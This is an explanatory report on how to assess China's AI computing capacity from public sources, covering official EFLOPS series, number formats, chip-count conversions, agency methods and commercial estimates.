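# Assessing China's AI Computing Capacity from Public Sources

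## What an assessor needs and what Chinese sources provide

China's AI computing capacity is the combined speed of the AI chips in the country's data centres. Chinese officials call it 智能算力, "intelligent computing capacity", and count it separately from general-purpose computing and scientific supercomputing. Ministries, provinces, cities and companies publish figures for it many times a year, most often as a single total. People outside China usually have to work out for themselves which chips are included in that total, how many there are and where they are located.

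An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialised for the large amounts of parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Examples include Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPU and Huawei's Ascend. Chinese sources count these chips as "cards" (卡). *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips by late 2025. Nvidia accounted for about half of the units but over 66% of the computing capacity in use, so the number of chips is a poor guide to capacity.

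Capacity matters because developers train large models by running thousands of these chips together for weeks, and then need more of them to serve users. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which gives the clearest account of the problems with the Chinese data, reports that the computation used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. A country short of chips can train fewer and smaller models. The US has therefore restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the controls in 2023, extended them to Nvidia's China-market H20 chip in April 2025 and partly loosened them later that year. Despite the controls, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100). The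 median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the computing power in the country.

The controls apply to individual chip models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a US Commerce Department rule, allows case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial for a chip bound for China only if its "total processing performance", a score of arithmetic speed, is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies. Exporters must also limit shipments of a given product to China and Macau to half of what has gone to customers in the United States. An assessor could check conditions like these against a list of chips by model, but not against a national total.

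*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that computing power should be the principal unit for measuring technological competition between the United States and China. It also warns of analysts who measure what is easy to quantify instead of what matters. Analysts who rely on a published total can easily make this mistake.

### The units

One FLOPS (also written FLOP/s) is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, per second. A petaFLOPS (PFLOPS) is 10^15 FLOPS and an exaFLOPS (EFLOPS) is 10^18, so 1 EFLOPS is 1,000 PFLOPS. Chinese notices often shorten PFLOPS to "P" and count in units of ten thousand (万). For example, Lian (2026) gives the computing capacity of Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, as more than 12.5万P, which is 125,000 PFLOPS, or 125 EFLOPS.

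The everyday comparisons that officials like to add to computing figures are too inconsistent to help an assessor. In the glossary to the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and five other bodies equated 1 EFLOPS with 2 million mainstream notebook computers, or 0.5 trillion operations per second each. The Beijing government's *Beijing's Largest Single Intelligent Computing Cluster Unveiled* (2025) equates 10,000P, which is 10 EFLOPS, with 5 million "high-performance notebooks", or 2 trillion operations per second each. The second figure per notebook is four times the first. The difference may come from better notebooks or from a different number format, since a chip runs faster with shorter, less precise numbers. MIIT's glossary doesn't specify a format when it defines the EFLOPS.

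### The record for one system

For each installation an assessor would like to have the chip model, the number of chips, the site, the date on which it began operating, the precision (number format) behind any performance figure, and the power demand. Model and number do most of the work, because together they give peak performance:

peak performance = number of chips × peak speed of one chip

Take Colossus, the system of the American company xAI and the largest that Pilz and colleagues knew of in March 2025. It had 200,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, each with a peak of about 1 PFLOPS in a 16-bit format:

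200,000 × 10^15 FLOPS = 2 × 10^20 FLOPS = 200 EFLOPS

An assessor can easily calculate total computing capacity from the number and type of chips, but cannot work out the number and type from the total alone. A reported "10 EFLOPS" could mean 10,000 chips of the H100's class or 40,000 chips a quarter as fast.

Peak performance is also an advertised maximum. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), MIIT's research academy, surveyed industry practice for its 2025 report on the uses of AI computing infrastructure, *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告*. CAICT describes a cluster as doing rather well if it turns 40–50% of its theoretical speed into useful training work. An assessor also benefits from knowing the chip model, because FLOPS leave out features such as memory speed. Nvidia's H20 has about a seventh of the H100's raw speed, but Pilz and colleagues note that its fast memory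 lets it perform comparably on some inference work (running a finished AI model).

The site matters because a hundred small centres are not equivalent to one large one. CAICT estimates that training a foundation model with hundreds of billions of parameters takes an EFLOPS-scale cluster with about ten thousand high-end cards, while a centre of around 100 PFLOPS is enough for inference or for fine-tuning smaller models. A hundred centres of that smaller size have a nominal total of 10 EFLOPS but may be unable to train one frontier model together. For this reason, Pilz and colleagues count chips as one AI supercomputer only if they share a contiguous campus. They concede that Google DeepMind and OpenAI have trained models across several campuses, so the criterion is imperfect.

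An assessor needs dates to tell working machines from planned ones. The total of "more than 62 EFLOPS" that CAICT quotes for Shenzhen in March 2025 includes capacity still under construction, and an assessor can't tell from that figure alone how much was already built.

Finally, an assessor can use power to check the other figures. Pilz and colleagues estimate a system's peak demand by multiplying the rated power of one chip by the number of chips, then by a factor for the rest of the server equipment, and then by the data centre's overhead for cooling and power supply. Colossus needed about 300 MW, or 1.5 kW per chip including server equipment and overhead. If an owner claims a great many chips on a small grid connection, one of the two figures is wrong. The method is only approximate. Pilz and colleagues use a server equipment factor of 2.03, while Epoch AI's later *GPU Clusters Documentation*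 (2025) uses 1.82, which alone lowers the estimate by about a tenth.

### Who publishes what

MIIT regulates industry and telecommunications, and its spokespeople announce a national total at press conferences. *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) reports a July 2026 figure of 2,185 EFLOPS for the end of June, but mentions neither chips nor a number format. A vice-president of the China Center for Information Industry Development later gave a figure of 2,592 EFLOPS for the end of September, according to Interfax's *Китай намерен вчетверо увеличить общую производительность ИИ-систем к 2030 году*.

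The National Data Administration (NDA) issues a yearly report on "Digital China". The edition for 2025, as summarised in the state-run Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), gives totals of 1.59 million PFLOPS, 13.73 million standard racks and 42 large AI clusters. Officials' figures sometimes differ. MIIT announced 2,185 EFLOPS for the end of June, but Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that the director of the National Institute of Data Development gave 2.4 million PFLOPS, or 2,400 EFLOPS, for the same date.

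CAICT is the most useful of the official publishers because it sometimes explains its numbers. Its *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021) already estimated a national total and compared provinces. Its 2025 report labels the national figure of 788 EFLOPS for June 2025 as FP16, a 16-bit format. Most Chinese totals have no such label. The report also collects figures that cities and companies have released elsewhere.

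Provincial and city governments publish computing capacity totals for their own territory, often to show how they rank. The Jiangsu government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) gives a combined 88.29 EFLOPS for 284 data centres, of which 65.51 EFLOPS is AI capacity. Cities also announce single clusters, such as Beijing's 10,000P cluster.

The three state telecom operators, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, build many of the large centres and come closer to describing individual systems, but sources rarely give both a system's performance and its chip model. CAICT reports a performance of 6.93 EFLOPS for China Mobile's centre in Harbin but does not name the chips. For a much smaller pool run by China Mobile's Shandong branch, it lists 304 Tiangai 150 and 720 Tiangai 100 chips, both Chinese designs, but gives no performance figure. The Shandong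 entry is more useful because an assessor can look up the speed of a named chip but has no way to look up which chips the Harbin centre uses.

Outside government, the American market researcher IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur publish a joint annual report with an estimate for the current year and a forecast. The latest report, as covered in Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*, gives 2,576.5 EFLOPS for 2026 and 10,524.3 EFLOPS for 2030. The forecast warrants some caution because Inspur sells the servers that such growth would require.

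Chinese authorities probably know much more than they publish. The NDA's trial platform for a national computing network monitors 1,129 facilities. The Shanghai Data Bureau's 2026 call for partners, *关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知*, requires companies that want to supply computing power through the city's platform to report the type and scale of their resources. It is reasonable to infer that records for individual facilities exist and that officials add them up before publication.

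### Where the figures fall short

Pilz and colleagues ran into the results of this when they tried to enter Chinese systems in a database, and they describe three difficulties. Official announcements often omit the type and number of chips, and performance values often come without a precision. Computing zones made up of several separate campuses sometimes report one total for the whole zone. And some Chinese sources follow different conventions altogether, such as counting server racks, which do not convert easily into chips. (The "standard rack" of Chinese statistics is a unit of electrical power and need not correspond to a physical cabinet.)

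The uncertainties from these gaps multiply. Suppose a city reports a total without saying whether it counted in a 16-bit or an 8-bit format, which for many chips changes the figure by a factor of two. If the chips could also be either of two models, one three times as fast as the other, the possible number of chips spans a factor of six. Not knowing how many sites share the total makes the number at each site even less certain.

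Pilz and colleagues say these problems are "particularly common in China", but that they met similar ones in other countries. Amazon's cloud business, for instance, has described its clusters as having "more than 4,000" Nvidia A100 chips, and the cloud company Vultr has advertised "thousands" of AMD chips. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data cover 10–20% of existing capacity in China and a similar share in the United States. That is somewhat reassuring, but the Chinese estimate comes from comparing their entries with a national total by IDC, so it can be no more reliable than that total. The quality of the data also differs, as Chinese entries more often give only a reported performance, without a chip type.

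The dataset is the source of the much-quoted figures that about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance is in the United States and 15% in China. To compile it, the team ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster" in successive 12-day windows from January 2019 to March 2025. A language model, GPT-4o, extracted system names and chip counts from more than 20,000 web pages, producing about 2,500 candidates. The team checked these by hand and added systems from existing lists, including the Top500 ranking of supercomputers, to which Chinese owners stopped reporting in 2022. Two Chinese-language analysts searched separately for systems in China and Hong Kong. To qualify, a system needed, when it started up, at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer at that time. The dataset contains 501 systems from 2019 to 2025 and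 225 older ones.

Outsiders cannot retrace the search for Chinese systems. The authors withheld their method because Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports had since been censored or replaced with malware. In the public version of the data, Epoch AI conceals the names of Chinese systems and rounds their numbers to one significant figure, so an entry of 2 EFLOPS may stand for anything from 1.5 to 2.5. The precaution is understandable, but a reader who doubts a Chinese entry has to go back to the original announcements and do the work again.

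The steps in that work are best done in order, since an error in one carries into all the later ones. The assessor first establishes whether a total covers only AI chips or all computing, and whether it includes planned capacity as well as capacity in operation. The next step is to establish the number format, because figures can't be compared without it. If the source gives racks instead of FLOPS, the assessor uses electrical power to estimate the number of chips. A total for a zone, a province or a network then has to be divided among its sites, and the unnamed chips at each site have to be identified from clues in the announcement. The assessor then checks the sum against the number of chips that China could have made, bought or smuggled. A comparison with the United States doesn't mean much until all this is done.

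## Establishing what a national total counts

Officials announce most of China's national computing figures in speeches and at press conferences, so an assessor has to assemble the series from transcripts and news reports. Most of the figures come from MIIT. Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会:截至今年6月底智能算力规模达788EFLOPS* (2025) reports that vice-minister Xiong Jijun gave 788 EFLOPS for the end of June 2025 at an industry conference. Another vice-minister, Zhang Yunming, gave the next two figures. Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026) reports the one for the end of 2025, and Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) reports the one for March 2026. The ministry later gave 2,185 EFLOPS for June 2026.

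The two latest figures also come from officials. At a big-data trade fair, an NDA official put the total at 2.45 million PFLOPS, or 2,450 EFLOPS, as of the end of July, as reported by 高 and 向 (2026) in *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS*. Xie Cun, who heads MIIT's information and communications bureau, gave the September figure of 2,592 EFLOPS at a State Council press conference, and ITHome's *工信部：我国已建成 5G 基站 525.4 万座，千兆光网 10G PON 端口达 3340 万个* (2026) takes it from the official transcript. The authorities were still using this figure a month later, when the state broadcaster aired it on 20 November, as reported in ITHome's *今年前三季度我国数字产业收入超 32 万亿元，同比增长 14.8%* (2026). It appears to be the newest total for AI computing alone.

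MIIT's five-year plan for the information and communications industry sets a target of 9,800 EFLOPS for 2030, with the end of 2025 as the baseline.

| Capacity at end of | EFLOPS | Publisher | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | MIIT | 23 August 2025 |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | MIIT and NDA | 21 January and 8 June 2026 |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | MIIT | 21 April 2026 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | MIIT | 20 July 2026 |
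| July 2026 | 2,450 | NDA | 29 August 2026 |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | MIIT | 20 October 2026 |
| 2030 (target) | 9,800 | MIIT | September 2026 |

To reach the target, capacity would have to grow by about 44% a year from the end of 2025, or 37% a year from September 2026. MIIT reported growth of 146% for the year to September. Either the ministry is planning for a sharp slowdown or it has set a target it expects to beat.

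Before using these numbers, an assessor needs to know which agency did the counting, whether it counted AI chips or all computing, whether the machines are running, and whether the total comes from installed machines or from shipments. The announcements provide only some of this information, but an assessor can learn more by comparing the figures.

### Testing the series against its own growth rates

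MIIT usually gives a year-on-year growth rate with its total, and dividing one by the other recovers the figure for a year earlier:

2,185 ÷ 2.77 ≈ 789 EFLOPS (June 2025)

2,592 ÷ 2.46 ≈ 1,054 EFLOPS (September 2025)

The first result matches the 788 EFLOPS that MIIT announced at the time, so the ministry had not revised its old figure. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, evidently uses the same series. Its spokesman said capacity at the end of June was 2.8 times the level a year earlier, according to the Hong Kong news agency ET Net.

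The second result fills a gap in the table. With it, the amounts added in each quarter from July 2025 to September 2026 are 266, 536, 292, 303 and 407 EFLOPS. Capacity grew by 51% in the last quarter of 2025, and the addition was roughly twice as large as those in the quarters before and after.

One possible explanation is that owners hurried to finish projects before the end of the year, which was also the end of a five-year plan. Officials may also have found existing capacity they had missed, or widened the definition, though none of the announcements mentions a change in statistical scope. MIIT's plan has notes explaining whose data go into its figures for revenue, investment and research spending, but it has no such note for AI computing capacity.

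If MIIT did widen its count in late 2025 without revising the earlier figures, the growth rates of 177% and 146% partly reflect the wider count. A cautious assessor can avoid the doubtful quarter by starting from December 2025. Capacity grew by 63% in the nine months from then to September 2026, or about 92% a year. That is well below the headline rate but still very fast, and whether it is possible can be checked separately against chip supply.

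### MIIT and the National Data Administration

The two agencies give the same figure for the end of 2025. The NDA's 1.59 million PFLOPS, which Xinhua reported in June, equals MIIT's 1,590 EFLOPS.

Unless somebody misspoke, MIIT's figure for June 2026 and the NDA's for July probably no longer shared a definition. The table lists 2,185 EFLOPS for June (MIIT), 2,450 for July (NDA) and 2,592 for September. If all three shared one definition, China added 265 EFLOPS in July alone and then only 142 in August and September together. This is possible, since large clusters open on particular days, but it would be odd. The director of the National Institute of Data Development gave 2,400 EFLOPS for the end of June, which is about 10% above MIIT's figure but fits comfortably with the NDA's a month later.

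Linear interpolation between MIIT's June and September figures gives about 2,320 EFLOPS at the end of July, and the NDA's figure is some 6% higher. One conceivable reason is that the NDA includes finished facilities that have not yet gone into service. 高 and 向 report that the national computing hubs and three other designated zones hold over 85% of the country's capacity, and describe that capacity as "built" (已建成). But a single word in a news report is weak evidence, and neither agency has explained the difference.

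A regional figure weakly suggests which series other officials use. Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy* reports that the region had 297,000 PFLOPS of AI capacity in May, about one-seventh of the national total. Multiplying by seven gives 2,079 EFLOPS, almost exactly where MIIT's series would be at the end of May, but "about one-seventh" is too imprecise to rule out a higher total.

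An assessor should keep the two series separate and never calculate growth from one to the other. Comparing the NDA's July figure with MIIT's June figure would show apparent growth of 12% in a month, a rate that would nearly quadruple capacity in a year.

### AI computing, all computing and smaller pools

On 10 November 2026 the NDA gave a total of 3.1 million PFLOPS, or 3,100 EFLOPS, according to TMTPost's *中国算力总规模已达到310万PFLOPS，位居世界第二* (2026). The term used is 算力总规模, total computing capacity, without the word for "intelligent", so the figure does not appear to continue the series in the table. Interfax quotes both this total, which it attributes to the head of the NDA, and MIIT's 2,592 EFLOPS for AI. The difference would leave about 500 EFLOPS for general-purpose computing and supercomputers, and put the AI share at 84%. This inference is rough because the two figures come from different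 agencies and the larger one has no reference date. The larger figure may also add up speeds in different number formats.

An assessor can't use that 84% to estimate a province's AI capacity from its total computing capacity, because AI's share varies by province. By the provinces' own figures, AI accounts for 94% of capacity in Inner Mongolia (297,000 of 315,000 PFLOPS) but only 74% in Jiangsu.

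National totals are also hard to compare with supercomputer rankings. 陳, in *南華早報：中國工信部公布最新智能算力數字驚人！高出預估6000多倍*, relays a South China Morning Post report that MIIT's 1,882 EFLOPS was more than 6,000 times the capacity of China's machines in the Top500 ranking. That would put the ranked machines at about 0.3 EFLOPS. Some experts suspected a hidden "dark pool" of computing power. Jack Dongarra, a Turing Award winner whom the newspaper consulted, explained the gap by saying that China no longer submits its most advanced machines and that performance figures for AI usually run higher than those for general computing. The Top500 also ranks machines by measured speed on a 64-bit benchmark. Global Times' *China's LineShine retains top supercomputer ranking in the world* (2026) reports that even LineShine, the Chinese machine that now leads the ranking, reaches only 2.198 EFLOPS on it.

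The categories also overlap. A cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made cards opened in 2026 at a node of the national supercomputing network in Zhengzhou, and its operators use it for both scientific computing and AI, according to HK01's *中國首個全國產10萬卡AI超集群投用 算力相當全人類計算200年*. The article does not make clear whether officials count the whole cluster as AI capacity, and a cluster this large would noticeably affect the national total.

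Some published figures cover much less than the country. They are easy to mistake for national totals because national agencies announce them:

| Figure | EFLOPS | Date | Share of the national AI total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity that the NDA's platform monitors | 1,450 | July 2026 | 59% |
| Capacity pooled on the national "computing internet" platform | 362 | September 2026 | 14% |
| Capacity that the NDA's trial platform can schedule | 110 | End of 2025 | 7% |

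The first figure comes from 高 and 向, the second from a United Daily News report on an industry conference in Wuhan, and the third from Global Times. The monitored share also affects the quality of the national total. If the NDA monitors 1,450 of the 2,450 EFLOPS it counts, it must get the other 1,000 another way, presumably from reports by owners and local governments.

### Running, finished or planned

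Chinese announcements are clearer about whether racks are in use than about whether chips are. At the 2025 conference, Xiong cited 10.85 million standard racks "in use" (在用) and, in the next clause, an AI capacity of 788 EFLOPS, without repeating the qualifier. The NDA's report follows the same pattern. It is reasonable to assume that the capacity is also in use, but neither source states this explicitly.

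The Envision Galaxy Campus in Inner Mongolia shows how planned capacity can get mixed up with operating capacity. It officially went into operation in August 2026, and Global Times gives its "planned total capacity" as 2 gigawatts, but most of the campus could still be under construction. If a local government adds the planned figure to its total, it counts capacity years before it is built.

A machine can also be in service without being busy. AFPBB News' *中国のAI向け計算能力が2185EFLOPSに到達 人型ロボットは世界の過半数に* (2026) gives an overall utilisation rate of 71.4% for China's computing facilities in June 2026. MIIT's total measures capacity, so it presumably includes the idle part.

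Some numbers in an announcement may also be older than others. AFPBB News reports 52 sites with over 10,000 AI chips each at the end of June, and Interfax reports 52 at the end of September. MIIT's count of national capacity rose by 407 EFLOPS between those dates. All of that capacity may have gone into existing sites and smaller ones, but it seems at least as likely that someone reused the June count.

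### CAICT's two measures

MIIT does not explain how it calculates its totals. The best available account of the methods behind such figures is in CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* (2022), which gives two different totals for all computing in 2021, 202 EFLOPS and 140 EFLOPS.

The larger is what CAICT calls the capacity of computing devices. It estimates this from sales:

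device compute = sum over the last six years of (servers shipped in the year × average performance of a server in that year)

CAICT applies the formula separately to general-purpose servers, which gives 95 EFLOPS, and to AI servers, which gives 104 EFLOPS. It then adds 3 EFLOPS for supercomputers, mainly from published rankings. The six-year period is an accounting convention. CAICT explains in its 2021 edition that servers generally last six years, so shipments over that period roughly equal the number of machines in existence.

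The smaller total, 140 EFLOPS, is infrastructure compute, and CAICT takes it from MIIT. It starts from buildings instead of sales:

infrastructure compute = sum over data centres of the performance of the servers installed there

The two methods go wrong in different places. The following comparison is an inference from the way they work:

| | Device compute | Infrastructure compute |
|---|---|---|
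| Retired machines | Includes machines scrapped within six years; omits older ones still running | Omits them, if operators report removals |
| Unsold or idle stock | Includes it once the manufacturer has shipped it | Omits servers in warehouses; includes installed servers that stand idle |
| Private servers | Includes them wherever they end up | Omits those in company premises that the survey doesn't reach |
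| Chinese-owned capacity abroad | Omits it | Omits it |

The six-year rule affects the AI total less than unsold stock does, because most of the machines are new. CAICT reports that AI capacity grew by 85% in 2021, from about 56 to 104 EFLOPS, so nearly half of the total had been added within the year. If a quarter of that year's additions had still been unsold in December, the working total would have been 12 EFLOPS lower, or 92.

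The server counts make it doubtful that servers outside the data centres explain the whole gap of 62 EFLOPS between 202 and 140. CAICT gives cumulative shipments of 19.6 million general-purpose servers and a little over 500,000 AI servers, about 20.1 million in all, and puts the number of servers in data centres at 19 million. The server counts differ by only about 5%, while the computing capacity totals differ by 31%. In CAICT's figures, an AI server averages roughly 200 teraFLOPS and a general-purpose server 5. To account for the whole gap, the servers outside the data centres would have to include about 300,000 AI servers, more than half of all those shipped in six years. Company server rooms may have held that many, but MIIT may also have assumed a lower speed per server or used a different number format.

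Even CAICT changed its method between editions, estimating the world's AI capacity from shipments of accelerator chips in 2021 and from shipments of AI servers a year later. It left out personal computers, phones and edge devices (small computers placed close to where data is generated), and the 2021 edition also omits Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan.

MIIT's current series probably derives from the infrastructure measure. Xie presented the September figure under the heading of infrastructure, and the ministry tends to announce AI capacity together with data-centre racks. CAICT's figure of 104 EFLOPS for 2021 is not comparable enough to extend the series backwards, because it is based on shipments and uses a 32-bit format, whereas CAICT and the NDA label recent totals as 16-bit.

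### The IDC and Inspur estimates

IDC and Inspur publish a series that does not depend on MIIT's announcements. In their 2025 report, they put China's AI capacity at 725.3 EFLOPS for 2024, up 74.1%. According to People's Daily's coverage of the report, IDC forecast that capacity would grow 43% in 2025 and double between 2024 and 2026. These forecasts imply about 1,037 EFLOPS in 2025 and about 1,450 in 2026.

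Their September 2026 report gives a very different picture. Its 2,576.5 EFLOPS for 2026 is an increase of 87.9%, which implies a figure for 2025:

2,576.5 ÷ 1.879 ≈ 1,371 EFLOPS

The forecast of 10,524.3 EFLOPS for 2030 confirms this. Global Times puts annual growth from 2025 at 50.3%, which implies a 2025 figure of about 1,372 EFLOPS.

| Year | IDC and Inspur, 2025 report | IDC and Inspur, 2026 report | Official, end of year |
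|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 725 | – | – |
| 2025 | 1,037 (forecast) | 1,371 (implied) | 1,590 |
| 2026 | 1,450 (forecast) | 2,577 (estimate) | 2,592 by September |

IDC and Inspur raised their figure for 2025 by about a third and their figure for 2026 by more than three-quarters. The new 2025 figure is still 14% below the official one, and MIIT's total for September 2026 had already passed their forecast for the whole year. But their growth rate of 87.9% is close to the 92% a year that MIIT's figures give when the doubtful quarter is left out.

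MIIT's figure also moved from below IDC's to above it during 2025. If IDC's figure rose smoothly from 725 EFLOPS in 2024 to 1,371 in 2025, it was nearly 1,000 in the middle of the year, well above MIIT's 788 for June. Even the old forecast gives a midpoint of about 870. By December, MIIT's figure was higher. A fixed difference in definition would have kept one series above the other, so this is another reason to suspect that MIIT's count became more complete, or broader, in the second half of 2025. It is not proof, because IDC may date its annual figures differently and may also have revised its 2024 figure.

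Inspur has a commercial interest in high numbers because it sells servers and builds AI data centres. People's Daily describes one centre in Jinan that the company assembled from 119 prefabricated containers in 120 days. So far, however, the forecasts have been lower than the official figures, and an assessor who had reduced them to allow for Inspur's interest would have been further from those figures.

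## Recovering the number format behind a performance figure

The number of chips needed to supply one EFLOPS depends on how many bits each number has. An Nvidia H100 performs about 34 trillion operations a second on 64-bit numbers and almost 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers. An assessor who doesn't know the format behind a total could therefore misjudge the number of chips by a factor of nearly 60. Totals in different formats also can't be compared, which matters because China's official series appears to have changed format in early 2025.

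### The formats

Computers store a floating-point number as a sign, an exponent that sets the number's size, and a fraction that holds its digits. A format's name gives its total number of bits.

| Format | Bits for sign, exponent and fraction | Decimal digits | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 (double precision) | 1, 11, 52 | about 16 | Scientific simulation, the Top500 ranking |
| FP32 (single precision) | 1, 8, 23 | about 7 | General computing, older AI training |
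| FP16 (half precision) | 1, 5, 10 | about 3 | AI training and inference |
| FP8 | 1, 4, 3 or 1, 5, 2 | about 1 | Newer AI training and inference |
| FP4 | 1, 2, 1 | less than 1 | Inference on the newest chips |

Chips process shorter numbers faster for two reasons. First, the circuit that multiplies the fraction parts of two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length. Counting the leading bit that the format doesn't store, an FP32 multiplier combines 24 × 24 = 576 pairs of bits and an FP16 multiplier combines 11 × 11 = 121, so several FP16 multipliers can fit in the space of one FP32 multiplier. Second, memory and wiring carry twice as many 16-bit numbers as 32-bit numbers in the same time.

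AI models work surprisingly well with less precise numbers. Pilz and colleagues note that between 2019 and 2025 developers moved training from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, and partly to 8-bit ones. In People's Daily's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025), an engineer at the Chinese chip designer Moore Threads credits FP8 with doubling computing efficiency, but the article adds that FP8's small range can cause errors when a program adds up many terms. Developers therefore mix formats within one training run.

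When the same circuits handle both formats, halving the number of bits usually doubles the advertised speed. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) gives the processor in LineShine, a Shenzhen supercomputer, a peak of 60.3 teraFLOPS (TFLOPS, 10^12 FLOPS) in FP64, 120.6 in FP32 and 241.2 in FP16. The increase from FP32 to FP16 is much larger on Nvidia's AI chips, because ordinary FP32 arithmetic runs on general-purpose circuits, while FP16 runs on dense blocks of multipliers built for matrices, which Nvidia calls tensor cores.

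Advertised speeds can also be "dense" or "sparse". Since the A100, Nvidia's chips have been able to skip two out of every four values in a matrix if the developer has first set those two to zero. This doubles the nominal speed. Few developers train large models this way, so the dense figure is more useful. Pilz and colleagues use only advertised dense performance in their dataset. Nvidia's H100 data sheet displays the sparse figure prominently, with the sparsity noted only in a footnote.

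### From PFLOPS to chips

The next table gives peak speeds in TFLOPS for five chips that matter in China. The A100 and H100 values are Nvidia's figures for the fastest version of each chip. The H20 values are the commonly cited ones. The values for Huawei's Ascend chips are approximate, and the 910B comes in several versions whose speeds differ by tens of percent. A dash means that the chip lacks the format or that no figure is reliable enough to use.

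| Chip | FP64 | FP32, ordinary | FP16, dense | FP16, sparse | FP8, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 9.7 (19.5 on matrix units) | 19.5 | 312 | 624 | – |
| Nvidia H100 | 34 (67 on matrix units) | 67 | 989 | 1,979 | 1,979 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1 | 44 | 148 | – | 296 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | – | – | about 320 | – | – |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | – | – | about 780 | – | – |

A published system total supports the last value. *Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development* (People's Posts and Telecommunications News, 2025) gives the speed of Huawei's Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD as 300 PFLOPS. The system has 384 of the 910C chips, so this is about 781 TFLOPS per chip.

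Suppose a city announces a centre of "1,000 PFLOPS", or 1 EFLOPS, and an assessor wants to know how many H100s that is:

number of chips = 10^18 FLOPS ÷ peak speed of one chip in the assumed format

| Assumed format | H100 peak (TFLOPS) | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| FP8, sparse | 3,958 | 253 |
| FP8, dense, or FP16, sparse | 1,979 | 505 |
| FP16, dense | 989 | 1,011 |
| FP32, ordinary | 67 | 14,925 |

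Confusing neighbouring rows at the top of the table makes the estimate wrong by a factor of two, and mistaking ordinary FP32 for dense FP16 by a factor of 15. The chip model also matters, since the same 1,000 PFLOPS in dense FP16 would take about 3,200 A100s or 6,800 H20s.

### The break of early 2025

China's official figures for AI capacity were small until the end of 2024. China Daily's *China charging ahead in computing power* (2025) reports MIIT figures for that date of 280 EFLOPS for all computing and 90 EFLOPS for AI. People's Posts and Telecommunications News then reported an MIIT figure of 748 EFLOPS for AI in the first quarter of 2025, and in August MIIT announced 788 EFLOPS for the end of June.

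These figures make little sense as growth, because AI capacity would have multiplied by more than eight in three months and then grown by 5% in the next three. People's Daily nevertheless compared the 788 EFLOPS with the earlier 90 and called the difference a "significant increase".

CAICT's *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024 年）* (2025) cites MIIT for a total of 230 EFLOPS at the end of 2023 and labels the figure FP32. The 280 EFLOPS for 2024 continues that series, so it is probably FP32 too. MIIT's 2023 action plan had set targets of 220, 260 and 300 EFLOPS for 2023, 2024 and 2025, with AI's share rising from 25% to 35%. The reported totals for 2023 and 2024 slightly exceeded those targets.

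The plan doesn't specify a format, but the equivalents in its glossary suggest FP32. MIIT equates 1 EFLOPS with five Tianhe-2A supercomputers, 500,000 mainstream server processors or 2 million notebooks. A Beijing government glossary gives the same equivalents and expresses data-centre computing capacity in FP32. Tianhe-2A's peak performance is also consistent with FP32. Each machine peaks at about 0.1 EFLOPS in FP64, so five would reach about 0.5 EFLOPS, or about 1 EFLOPS in FP32 if they run twice as fast in that format.

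The later figures are in FP16. CAICT labels the 788 EFLOPS figure that way, and working backwards from the June 2026 total, also labelled FP16, using MIIT's growth rate gives the same number. The newspaper report doesn't label the 748 EFLOPS for March 2025, but that figure is so close to 788 that it is almost certainly in FP16 too. The switch therefore came between the December 2024 and March 2025 figures, though none of these documents announces it.

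A change of format can account for a jump of this size only if MIIT had previously counted each chip at its actual FP32 speed. The required ratio is 748 ÷ 90 ≈ 8.3, including a quarter's real growth. According to the chip table, dense FP16 is 16 times as fast as ordinary FP32 on an A100, 15 times on an H100 and 3.4 times on an H20. A fleet with equal numbers of A100s and H20s would have a ratio of 7.2, so 8.3 is plausible for a mixed fleet. If MIIT had instead estimated FP32 speed as half the FP16 speed, the change of format would have raised the 90 EFLOPS to only 180, and MIIT must also have counted about four times as much hardware as before.

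The newspaper report also describes the 748 EFLOPS as 35% of the country's computing power, which implies a total of 748 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 2,140 EFLOPS, against the 280 reported for three months earlier. Non-AI capacity would have had to rise from 190 to about 1,390 EFLOPS in those three months. More likely, the reporter combined a new FP16 figure with a share from the old FP32 series, or with the plan's 35% target for 2025. Adding the 748 EFLOPS to the earlier 190 for other computing gives a total of about 940 EFLOPS and an AI share of 80%.

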